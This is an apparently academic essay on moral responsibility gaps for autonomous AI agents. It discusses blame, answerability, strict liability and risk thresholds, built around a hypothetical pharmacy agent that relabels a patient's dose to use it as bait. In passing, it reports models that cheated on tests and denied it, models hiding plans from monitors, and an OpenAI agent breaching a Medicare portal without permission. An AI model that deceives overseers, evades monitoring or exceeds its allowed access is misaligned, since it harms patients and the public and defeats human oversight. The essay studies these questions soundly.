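But correcting a machine is not the same as holding it responsible, since we also correct a clock that runs slow. Asking a machine for its reasons has a similar problem, because a record of what happened inside it may explain what caused its action but does not justify it. Language-model agents can state reasons in plain English, but the models that AISI caught cheating did not reliably admit it when asked, so we cannot assume that what a model says about itself is honest.

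Tigard's argument is more convincing about people, since even blameless designers can be answerable. But Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. To show that there is no gap at all, Tigard would need to show that the other practices give us everything we want from blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think these practices fall short, because when a machine does harm, we first want someone to blame. They give little argument for this, and some families might care more about an honest explanation.

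### Whether a gap would be bad

The philosopher Peter Königs asks why it would be a problem if nobody were blameworthy for what some machines do. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. But this is only an argument about the word "gap". If the word already implies that something is wrong, Königs can describe the same cases as harms for which nobody is blameworthy and ask what is wrong with those.

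*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a fuller defence of his position. It considers two purposes of holding people responsible: preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity. If a recruitment program ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix the program even if no one is a candidate for punishment. Punishment is also not the only way to affirm a dead soldier's dignity, since a funeral does so too.

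One objection is that repairs come after the harm, whereas the threat of blame can prevent it. But excusing careful designers would not remove this threat as long as careless ones could still be blamed. The real danger is that careless designers will pass for careful ones, especially when designers hold most of the evidence, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

The funeral is a less convincing substitute for blame. We also hold funerals for people who die of old age, so a funeral cannot show that someone wronged the dead person. Königs has a better reply in the chapter's claim that punishment is a response to the denial of a victim's worth that was part of the crime, because if nobody denied the sixth patient's worth, there is nothing for punishment to respond to.

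Her family may find this hard to accept, since the agent used her medicine as bait. Nyholm discusses the philosopher John Danaher's worry about "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of such harms, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes such as resentment and indignation. Unanswered resentment is bad for a family, but it does not prove that there ought to be a culprit, since people sometimes resent doctors who did nothing wrong.

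*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. When a pharmacy has too few doses, for example, whoever distributes them must fail someone, and letting a machine decide could spare a pharmacist years of guilt. This is a reason to delegate a choice between permissible options, but a much weaker one if morality forbids one of the options, such as taking a patient's dose.

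### Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the concept itself. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human being. They allow that we could blame the agent if it were a moral agent. If it is not, they argue, the definition contradicts itself:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
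2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. A responsibility gap requires blame to be both fitting and impossible.
5. So there are no responsibility gaps.

This is a good argument against their definition, but a defender of the gap can make a weaker claim. She can say that somebody *seems* to be to blame but nobody is, or that the victims need a culprit and do not have one. A need can be impossible to meet without being contradictory, as when six patients each need a dose of medicine and the pharmacy has five. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks concede in a footnote that there are other useful definitions of a gap, on which responsibility is not missing.

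Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that gaps seem real because we compare machines to humans who would be responsible for the same acts, which they call the "anthropomorphic mistake". Sparrow, for example, points out that a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Johannes Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition, so that a gap exists when nobody is responsible for something that a human would have been responsible for doing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say we should instead compare a machine that lacks moral agency to a young child, and we can accept that nobody is to blame for what a young child does.

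They propose that we worry about control gaps instead. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that cannot do this may still be able to imitate it by behaving as if it responded to such reasons. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, exposing others to unacceptable risk. The drunk driver has a control gap, unlike the sober driver. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some human weaknesses.

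Enablers have a duty to prevent or close these gaps. They can keep people in control of the machine, make it safer, regulate its use, or perhaps one day make it a moral agent. In the pharmacy, the designers would have to find out how often the agent harms patients and reduce that rate before anyone dies, which is more useful than arguing about blame afterwards.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an acceptable level of risk does not make each remaining harm an accident. An employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible if she does something wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the employee, unlike the machine, is a moral agent whom we can blame directly.

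A more serious problem is that they think an accident for which nobody is to blame must fall within acceptable risk. Suppose that the agent has a hidden tendency to use patients' doses as bait, that it kills one patient a year in every hospital, and that no available test could have revealed this. The risk is unacceptable, so the agent has a control gap. This correctly implies that the designers should fix the agent, but nobody, including the designers, is to blame for the deaths.

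*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the current concept defective, and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This usefully separates questions about knowledge from questions about control. But new labels don't settle who, if anyone, is responsible when investigators know everything and find no fault.

### The careful designer

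The disputed cases are those in which a machine does harm even though its designers did everything anyone could reasonably ask. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted. In the pharmacy example, suppose the designers tested the agent with thieves and shortages, forbade it to use reserved doses, monitored its decisions and warned the hospital about the remaining risks. Nobody could have been expected to foresee that the agent would relabel the sixth patient's dose as expired stock, which the rule did not cover, and leave it out as bait. Suppose also that the agent saves many more patients than it harms, so releasing it was justified.

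In a parallel case, a refrigerator in the same pharmacy passes every inspection despite a tiny crack in a valve. One night it fails and spoils the dose. The sixth patient dies, and everyone agrees that this is a blameless accident. If the agent's designers were as careful as the refrigerator's, they cannot be more blameworthy, so deniers of the gap conclude that the first death was an accident too.

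Defenders of the gap can answer that the refrigerator made no choice and would have spoiled whatever was inside, whereas the agent compared its options and used this particular dose because thieves would want it. The patient died because her medicine was useful to a plan. People normally blame whoever made such a plan, but in the agent's case there is nobody to blame. Sparrow imagined something like this in 2007, and language-model agents make it more vivid because they often write out a plan before they act.

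Defenders can add that a human pharmacist used to make these decisions. If she had used the dose as bait, the family could have blamed her, but the hospital has replaced her with something that nobody can blame. The refrigerator did not replace anyone in this way. This comparison avoids the anthropomorphic mistake because it assumes only that the agent has taken over a person's job, not that it resembles a person.

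Those who deny that a responsibility gap exists can reply that animals also make choices of a kind. A carefully trained police horse may pick out a bystander and kill him with a kick. People gave the horse its job, but if its trainers and rider did nothing wrong, most of us would call the death an accident. So a harm does not seem to create a responsibility gap just because something like a choice caused it and people gave the chooser its role.

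The pharmacy agent differs from the horse because it made a plan that used its victim. But the more its planning resembles a person's, the harder it is to assume that the agent cannot be blameworthy, and if it can be, there is no gap. Defenders of the gap need the agent to fall in Sparrow's middle region, where the ten-year-olds who killed James Bulger seem to belong. Whether a language-model agent also belongs there depends on what kind of planning it does, which cannot be determined just from a plan written in English.

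The designers' own blame is the same for the agent's act as for the refrigerator's failure. The cases differ in what people can be asked to explain. The family can ask why the agent chose this patient, a question that doesn't arise with a refrigerator, and why the hospital let the agent make such decisions at all.

It is hard to say how often designers will be this careful and still have no warning. The abilities that make an agent's act look like a choice also make the agent easier to supervise, since designers can set its goals and monitor its written plans. A company that could have read the plan to use the dose as bait but did not look was not careful. But if models become better at hiding their plans from monitors, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest they may, even a company that looks could find nothing wrong.

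## Accepting responsibility and paying for harm without fault

Suppose the pharmacy's designers took every reasonable precaution, so that nobody is to blame for the sixth patient's death. Some philosophers and lawmakers think somebody can still take responsibility for it. A person might volunteer to answer for the death, her job might require her to, or the law might make her company pay compensation. These proposals accept that there is a gap and try to fill it with different kinds of responsibility.

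### Signing a blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's reasons for clearing the programmer and the machine, but they think he overlooked someone who could be held responsible. Before an army deploys such a machine, a person of very high rank, such as a president or a general, could agree to accept the blame and punishment for whatever it does. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

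In Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, the general's agreement connects her to the machine's acts, even if she did nothing else to cause them. They compare this to the word "chair", which refers to chairs only because speakers treat it as doing so. They admit that blaming someone without a causal link is normally scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. The general has volunteered, unlike the officers whom Sparrow thought it unfair to punish. Champagne and Tonkens add that a ship's captain already accepts blame for what her officers do, as part of her job.

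The proposal would give a general good reason to test a machine thoroughly, because she would expect to be punished for its crimes. Champagne and Tonkens also conclude that the army should not deploy a machine if nobody is willing to sign for it. However, they make signing a condition of holding the office, so a general could refuse only by giving up her post. She can also consent only to her own punishment, and the people the machine may kill have not consented to anything.

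The philosopher Maximilian Kiener raises the more serious problem that blame is fitting only if someone is at fault. We can already blame the general if she was careless, so her signature adds nothing in that case. Nor can it make blame fitting if she was not careless, just as people cannot become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are.

This objection seems right. A father can pay his daughter's speeding fine, but no court should let him serve her prison sentence, even if he sincerely consents, because he would still be innocent. Champagne and Tonkens might reply that the general is to blame for deploying such a machine at all, but then she would be equally to blame if she had signed nothing.

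A signature might still expose the general to a legal penalty. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike war crimes. The penalty would be fairer if the general had more freedom to refuse, but then it would be less certain that anyone would sign. So a blank check could make the general answerable and perhaps liable, but not blameworthy in the way Champagne and Tonkens wanted.

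### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener keeps the idea that people can make themselves responsible by saying so, but he limits it to answerability. He compares taking responsibility to promising. If you promise to help a friend move house, you take on an obligation, and your friend gains the power to release you. Similarly, an engineer could tell the sixth patient's family that she will answer for what the agent did. She would then owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology and an effort to prevent further deaths. She could take responsibility in this way after the death as well as before it.

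Kiener's argument starts from the philosopher David Owens's view that we have the power to promise because it is good for people to have some control over what others owe them. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want someone to owe them one, so that the death is more than a misfortune for an insurance company to process. The right to demand the explanation, or to let the matter rest, gives them an active part in what happens next. Kiener adds that nobody could reasonably reject a moral principle that lets people make themselves answerable in this way.

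A stranger who claimed responsibility for the agent would not help the family and might insult them. Kiener therefore limits the power to people involved in developing or using the system. Their offer is worth more if they were close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. The pharmacist who worked with the agent was closer to the death, while the engineers who trained it probably had more influence on what it did.

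One worry is that nobody will volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener replies that people may be obliged to do so when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it in a meaningful way. A hospital could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to justify than requiring someone to accept punishment, because asking a blameless person to explain what happened is not unjust.

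It is less clear that designers need a special power to become answerable, since the family can fairly demand answers from them whether or not they have volunteered. Kiener considers the objection that the victims' needs might be enough to create the duty. He replies that a man may badly want his neighbour to owe him a freshly painted house, but the neighbour does not owe him one as a result. That is true of neighbours, but designers made the system and hold most of the information about it.

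The power to take responsibility is more useful when many people could answer for a harm and each expects someone else to. If one engineer steps forward, the family has a definite person to ask. Kiener says that even people who deny responsibility gaps could accept this use of the power. It also fits his more recent view, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

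### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) agrees that designers may be blameless, but thinks they ought to take responsibility anyway. He describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

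Goetze explains this with what he calls moral entanglement. The parents have shaped how their child behaves, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. That uncertainty gives them a reason to take on some of the duties a culprit would have. This reason is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. Parents therefore usually have an obligation, while a citizen may have only a weak reason to apologise for her country's crimes.

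According to Goetze, designers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the rewards, and decide when training has succeeded. Their intentions therefore influence even behaviour they did not foresee. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. In the pharmacy case, they would owe the family an apology, an explanation and perhaps compensation, and would have to change the agent. They would have these duties of answerability and repair even though they were not blameworthy.

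The gravy example is convincing, but Goetze's explanation of it is less so. If the duty depends on how important a role is to someone's identity, an engineer who works only to pay the rent owes the family less than a colleague who loves the job. What each of them did and what each can now do to help seem more relevant. Goetze also extends entanglement to employees who had no direct role in the harm, which may be too broad. A receptionist at the AI company might feel ashamed of what happened, but the family can hardly demand an explanation from her.

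### Strict liability in Europe and California

Goetze also objects that using legal liability to close the gap "solves the wrong problem", because it does not tell us how to judge the people who pay. The objection is fair if we are looking for someone to blame. But the sixth patient's family may also need money, and the law can provide it even if philosophers still disagree about blame.

Liability is strict when a victim does not have to prove that the defendant was at fault. For example, a farmer may have to pay for damage his cattle do even if he took good care of his fences. A common justification is that people who create a risk and profit from it should bear its costs.

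The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies this approach to software, including AI systems. It entered into force in December 2024 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A machine's ability to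 learn can therefore be a reason to make the manufacturer pay under the directive, although Matthias thinks it excuses the manufacturer.

Manufacturers can still usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. This defence is not available if the defect is due to software within their control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as having control. Such a manufacturer could not use the defence even if the agent learned the bait trick at the hospital.

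Another defence matters more for the careful designer. A manufacturer is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, either at release or while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Member states may restrict this defence for some products. If no test known to science could have revealed the bait trick, the family might receive nothing, even under strict liability. But the designers would have to show that no one could have discovered the defect, so proof that they had made every reasonable check would not be enough.

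California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law does not impose strict liability, because the plaintiff must still prove whatever the ordinary law requires, which may include negligence.

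AB 316 in effect rules out Sparrow's excuse, so the pharmacy's designers could not defend themselves in a Californian court by saying that the agent made its own decision. They could still use Matthias's excuse and argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

### What OpenAI answered for in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence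 that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that OpenAI did not contact ministers directly because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter.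 Kwon gave the company's reasons, admitted that they were not good enough and described what it would do differently, so OpenAI answered for its response.

It is less clear how far OpenAI answered for the agent's act. Kwon said that the breach should not have happened, according to KBC and The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* says he apologized for the breach itself. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he called the breach accidental, and the specific failings he admitted concern what the company did after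 discovering it.

*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) separates three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. OpenAI accepted fault for its slow response. For the breach itself, it assumed some obligations and began to fulfil them, but saying that something should not have happened is not accepting fault for it.

To answer fully for the agent's act, OpenAI would also have to explain why it let an agent without the usual safeguards reach government websites, and what its staff expected the agent to do there. The answers might show that the company was careless, especially since its staff had already seen other agents use the internet without permission in May. If so, the company would be at fault and there would be no responsibility gap.

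### The retribution gap

The Medicare breach apparently injured nobody, but when a machine kills someone, an apology and compensation may not satisfy people who want to see somebody punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people who see an agent cause serious harm tend to look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and that they will do so more often as robots cause more harm. But robots are not fitting targets for punishment, and often their makers will not be either. Danaher fears this gap will lead people to look for scapegoats or lose trust in the law, though he thinks it could also help reformers who want criminal justice to depend less on retribution.

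One response is to use existing criminal law to find someone who can fittingly be held responsible. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) considers this option, drawing on the legal scholar Neha Jain. Danaher imagines a woman called Grace who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put it in his father's tea. The law can treat Grace as the poisoner because she used an innocent person to commit her crime. The same reasoning applies to a commander who uses a robot to kill illegally, provided she intends the killing or knows it will happen.

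If the robot goes beyond its orders, a prosecutor might turn to command responsibility. She would have to show that the commander had effective control over the robot, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. It is hard to show what the commander should have known if the robot behaves unpredictably. The prosecutor could argue that the commander was reckless, meaning that he disregarded a substantial risk. But lawyers disagree about whether he must have recognised the specific harm or only a general category that includes it, a dispute similar to the one about token and type foresight. The broader standard would make convictions easier, but Danaher notes that it could discourage the development of useful machines. Under any of these standards, a commander who took every reasonable precaution should go free, so the retribution gap remains in his case.

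In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher later welcomed some gaps because delegating a tragic choice spares people from either pretending that it is not tragic or suffering for it. But if the sixth patient's family wants someone punished, delegation leaves them with the retribution gap that Danaher described earlier, even though it relieves the pharmacist of her guilt.

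### Experiments on blame and delegation

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Christen tested Danaher's claim about retribution by asking people in the United States, Japan and Germany to judge Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This supports Danaher's claim that people look for a culprit, but it also suggests that many would see no responsibility gap, because they consider the machine the culprit. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that earlier studies also found people attributing responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans.

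In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked participants to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they made the reports themselves. When a machine made the reports and participants only set its general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 percent were honest. Honesty dropped much less when participants had to give the machine explicit rules.

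Participants who chose profit in this experiment could guess how the machine would get it, so there is no responsibility gap. But the experiment suggests that people are more willing to cheat when they can ask for a result without specifying how to achieve it. This is a problem for Danaher's case for welcome gaps. A hospital that lets a machine make tragic choices to spare its staff may also find it easier to give the machine goals that the staff would be ashamed to pursue themselves.

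Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people who supervise machines. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone in difficulty and had up to seven seconds per video to choose what it should do. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. The system always left the correct action available until the last flight, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

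Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the overall difference between the groups was significant (H = 98.87, p < .001). The groups that had a choice did not differ significantly from one another. Restricting people to a single action also improved their accuracy on the first nine flights, whereas restricting them to two or four did not. Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

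Participants who had a choice crashed more drones through their own mistakes, which may be why they felt more responsible. If they were thinking only of the last flight, their feelings were a poor guide to their actual responsibility, since nothing they could have done would have saved the drone.

Faas and colleagues also asked participants how responsible the AI system and its developer were. They state in the abstract that these judgments did not change between conditions, but in the detailed results, ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed significantly (H = 11.35, p < .01), specifically between participants with one action and those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not support the idea that people who feel less responsible themselves will hold the designer more responsible.

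These studies help predict how people will behave. For example, if the hospital gave a pharmacist a single button to approve whatever the agent proposed, it should not expect her to feel responsible for the outcome. But people's attitudes are much weaker evidence about who is responsible. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing people, and many people took the trials seriously, but that does not show that the pigs were guilty.

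Some philosophers think that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment. A critic might therefore reply that responsibility depends on our reactions, but even on this view the resentment has to be fitting. Kneer and Christen can tell us how willing people are to blame an autonomous weapon, but to know whether those people are right, we need an argument about what the weapon can understand and control.

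### Paying for a harm and breaking a constraint

The pharmacy's designers can owe the family an apology, an explanation and compensation without having broken the constraint against taking the sixth patient's dose. If they provide these things, that does not show that relocation survives the gap. The parents at the dinner apologise for gravy they did not pour. The manufacturer of a faulty refrigerator may have to compensate the family of a patient whose medicine the refrigerator spoiled, although the manufacturer did not take anybody's medicine. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to pay because its product was defective without deciding whether the company did anything that a constraint forbids.

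A duty to pay or explain also doesn't show that the designers did *not* infringe the constraint. The nurse who injected poison from a mislabelled bottle killed the patient, and she also owes his family an explanation. The designers may have the same duties whether they are like the nurse or like the parents at the dinner.

Goetze comes closest to connecting these duties with the act, because he thinks the designers' agency is mixed with the system's behaviour. But he bases the duties on uncertainty about where that agency ends, so the duties cannot resolve the uncertainty. Similarly, a general's signature on a blank check may determine whom the army punishes for a massacre, but not whether she killed anyone.

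## Whether constraints can still bind the designers

The designers could owe the family compensation whether or not they broke the constraint against taking a patient's medicine. Even if nobody can fairly blame them for what the agent learned, it does not follow that the constraint did not apply to them. A stronger argument for a similar conclusion depends on whether the act was theirs.

### Excuses and duties

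Someone needs an excuse only if they have broken a rule. Suppose a guest leaves a party in a coat that looks exactly like his own. He has a good excuse, but he needs it only because the coat belongs to somebody else. When he finds a stranger's keys in the pocket, he has to return the coat, even though he took it innocently. The nurse with the mislabelled bottle likewise needs her excuse because she broke a rule.

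A critic might reply that a rule cannot bind someone who has no way of knowing that he is breaking it. Whether this is right depends on what we mean by a duty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a man called Chris who decides to use the restroom down the hall, where a hungry bear is roaming. The bear gives Chris an objective reason to avoid the hall, but he has no subjective reason to avoid it because he has no evidence of a bear. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, separates what a person ought to do given the facts from what she ought to do given her beliefs. The guest ought to leave the coat on its hook given the facts, but he does nothing wrong by taking it given his beliefs.

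The designers are still bound by constraints even if, as the critic can therefore insist, only belief-relative duties can guide a decision. They knew that trained agents sometimes break rules to reach their goals, so they had some evidence of the danger, whereas Chris had no evidence of the bear. An excuse for the sixth patient's death does not settle what they owed her given that evidence, which is a question about risk.

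### Whose act it was

The stronger argument does not mention blame:

1. A constraint governs only an agent's own acts.
2. Taking the sixth patient's dose was not the designers' act.
3. So constraints apply to the designers only in what they did themselves, which was to train, test and release the agent.

Most deontologists would accept that constraints govern a person's own acts. A constraint against stealing, for example, forbids a pharmacist to steal medicine but does not require her to stop a porter from stealing it. However, a person's own acts include more than the movements of her body. If a shopkeeper rigs a gun to fire at anyone who opens his storeroom at night, and it hits a burglar, the shopkeeper has shot the burglar, even if he was asleep at the time and did not know who would come.

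Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, justifies constraints by an agent's relation to her would-be victims. If that is right, it seems relevant that the designers built a system on which patients' lives would depend. The pharmacist has no such connection to the porter's victims. This is a reason to read "own acts" broadly, but it does not show that everything a person sets in motion counts as her act.

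The shopkeeper set up his gun to do what it did, but nobody set up the pharmacy agent to use a dose as bait. How much this matters depends on how the designers trained the agent. Suppose they rewarded it only for low theft figures. They did not choose bait as a method, but they rewarded any method that worked, so the taking looks like something they did through the agent. An employer who pays a debt collector by results and never asks about his methods is in a similar position.

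The careful designers forbade the agent to use reserved doses, but it relabelled the sixth patient's dose as expired stock. It is a stretch to say that the designers took the dose. A defender of relocation could compare the relabelling to brake failure, since a driver whose brakes fail has still hit the pedestrian. The comparison works if the agent's choice was only a fault in a mechanism, but not if the agent had something like the autonomy that Sparrow describes.

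Even if the comparison works, it points to the hospital more than to the designers. The driver, not the brake manufacturer, hit the pedestrian. When the agent sends a ward the right drug, the hospital has dispensed it, so when the agent used the sixth patient's dose as bait, the hospital presumably deprived her of it. Relocation would then move the constraint against taking doses to the hospital, and the designers would need a constraint of their own. The case is less clear if the designers run the agent on their own computers and can change it every week, since a brake manufacturer has no such control over a car it has sold.

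It is plausible that the act was not the designers' if they forbade it, but doubtful if they rewarded it. Even when the act was not theirs, they have plenty to answer for, because training, testing and releasing the system are indisputably their own acts, and how they do these things determines much of what happens to patients.

### What each kind of gap would change

If a responsibility gap removes only blame, the designers still have the same duty. Suppose a learning agent causes a death, and its engineers read the log the next morning but leave it running. The same rule applied on both days, but the excuse they had for the death does not cover their decision to keep the agent running.

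People can owe only what they can do, so designers who cannot guarantee that the agent will leave reserved doses alone do not owe patients that guarantee. They can still owe patients tests, fixed rules and monitoring. Even if none of these worked, the designers would still control whether to release the agent. Patients' safety depends more on that decision when the designers can do less after release.

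If the act is not the designers' own, they need to replace the rule "Do not take a patient's dose" with one about releasing systems that might take a dose. Simpson and Müller apply this kind of rule when they blame Joseph Kony for killings by the children he armed.

The other gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe are less of a problem for relocation. If nobody can explain why the agent chose this patient, it is harder to check whether the designers did their duty, but they still had that duty. If the engineers were unaware of their duty to prevent harm, they can be faulted for that only because they had the duty.

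Arguments for responsibility gaps can lead to new prohibitions on people. Sparrow concludes that armies must not deploy weapons if nobody could be responsible for the resulting killings. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that because robots are not moral agents, the ethics for robots should be consequentialist, meaning that only outcomes matter. But they add that this does not make it permissible for people to build such robots.

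Sparrow's prohibition also seems to be a constraint in Portmore's sense. He bases it partly on respect for the people the weapons would kill, and an army that deployed one would presumably fail to show that respect even if it did so to stop two other armies from deploying theirs. Similarly, a company that releases an untested pharmacy agent cannot justify the release by pointing out that it kept two equally careless competitors out of the market. So a constraint can apply to the release itself, regardless of who is responsible for what the agent does afterwards.

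### From taking a dose to imposing a risk

When designers release an agent, they do not know whether it will ever take a patient's dose, so a rule about release has to address the risk that it will. Huemer considers three ways an absolute prohibition could treat an act that only might be of the kind it forbids.

The prohibition could cover every act that has any chance of being of that kind. This would rule out the pharmacy agent, but also every human pharmacist and nearly everything else people do. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* uses the example of making toast, which exposes someone else to a risk of dying in a fire, perhaps one in billions, though nobody has a right against other people making toast.

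The prohibition could instead cover only acts that are certain to be of the forbidden kind. Since hardly anything is certain, it would rarely apply, and the designers could release almost any agent without violating it.

The remaining possibility is a threshold probability above which the prohibition holds however much good the act would do. Below it, good enough consequences can justify the risk. Thresholds fit ordinary morality fairly well, since we let people drive past strangers but not play Russian roulette with them. They also look arbitrary. Tarsney asks how it could be perfectly all right to run a 27 percent risk of breaking a promise and strictly wrong to run a 28 percent risk.

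A threshold changes the designers' rule to something like "do not release an agent whose chance of wrongly taking a patient's dose is too high". But the chance could be measured per decision, per patient, or over the whole time the agent is in use, and these can differ enormously.

### How small risks add up

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example about skiers, which Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. According to your moral theory, you ought to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but you may never shoot one who is doing it by accident. You cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

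Suppose your threshold is 10 percent, and each of two skiers independently has a 9 percent chance of being innocent. Under the theory, you ought to shoot each of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent, so you also ought not to shoot both.

Huemer notes that many absolutists would not object to shooting the innocent skier, so he prefers the example of criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A jury that convicts only when it is nearly sure of guilt seems to respect this principle. But lawmakers know that a country that holds enough trials is virtually certain to punish somebody innocent.

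The problem is worse for the pharmacy agent because it makes so many decisions. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand, and each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance that the agent wrongly takes a dose. Each decision is then a thousand times safer than the threshold requires. Yet the combined risk passes the threshold after about a thousand decisions, and over five million it reaches the 99.3 percent calculated earlier. To keep the combined risk over five million decisions below one in a thousand, the designers would need an error rate of about one in five billion. To show with 95 percent confidence that they had achieved it, they would have to test the agent on about fifteen billion decisions without an error.

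An absolute constraint of this kind would permit each of the agent's decisions but forbid the designers from letting it make all of them. It would also forbid a health service from employing human pharmacists with the same error rate. Tarsney reports that Jackson and Smith, like Huemer, consider such problems fatal to at least the absolutist forms of deontology.

### Defending constraints under risk

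A deontologist could accept that the total risk matters, and say that a small risk becomes impermissible for someone who has already taken too many others. Huemer objects that the standard of proof in a trial would then depend on who was on the jury. One jury might need to be only 95 percent sure of guilt, while another might need to be 99 percent sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence. A company whose total risk was too high could also exploit the rule by splitting into many small companies that each stayed below the threshold, but patients would be just as likely to lose their medicine.

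It seems better to consider each patient's risk separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that the threshold view avoids the paradox if a constraint rests on considerations about individuals, such as what each person is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces a 17 percent risk of being shot while innocent, and no patient faces a 99.3 percent risk of losing her dose. If the agent makes two hundred decisions about a patient during her stay, her risk is about one in five thousand, below the threshold.

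This version would also usefully require designers to estimate the risk to the patients in the worst position. The average risk could be one in a million while the few patients who need a scarce drug face a much larger one.

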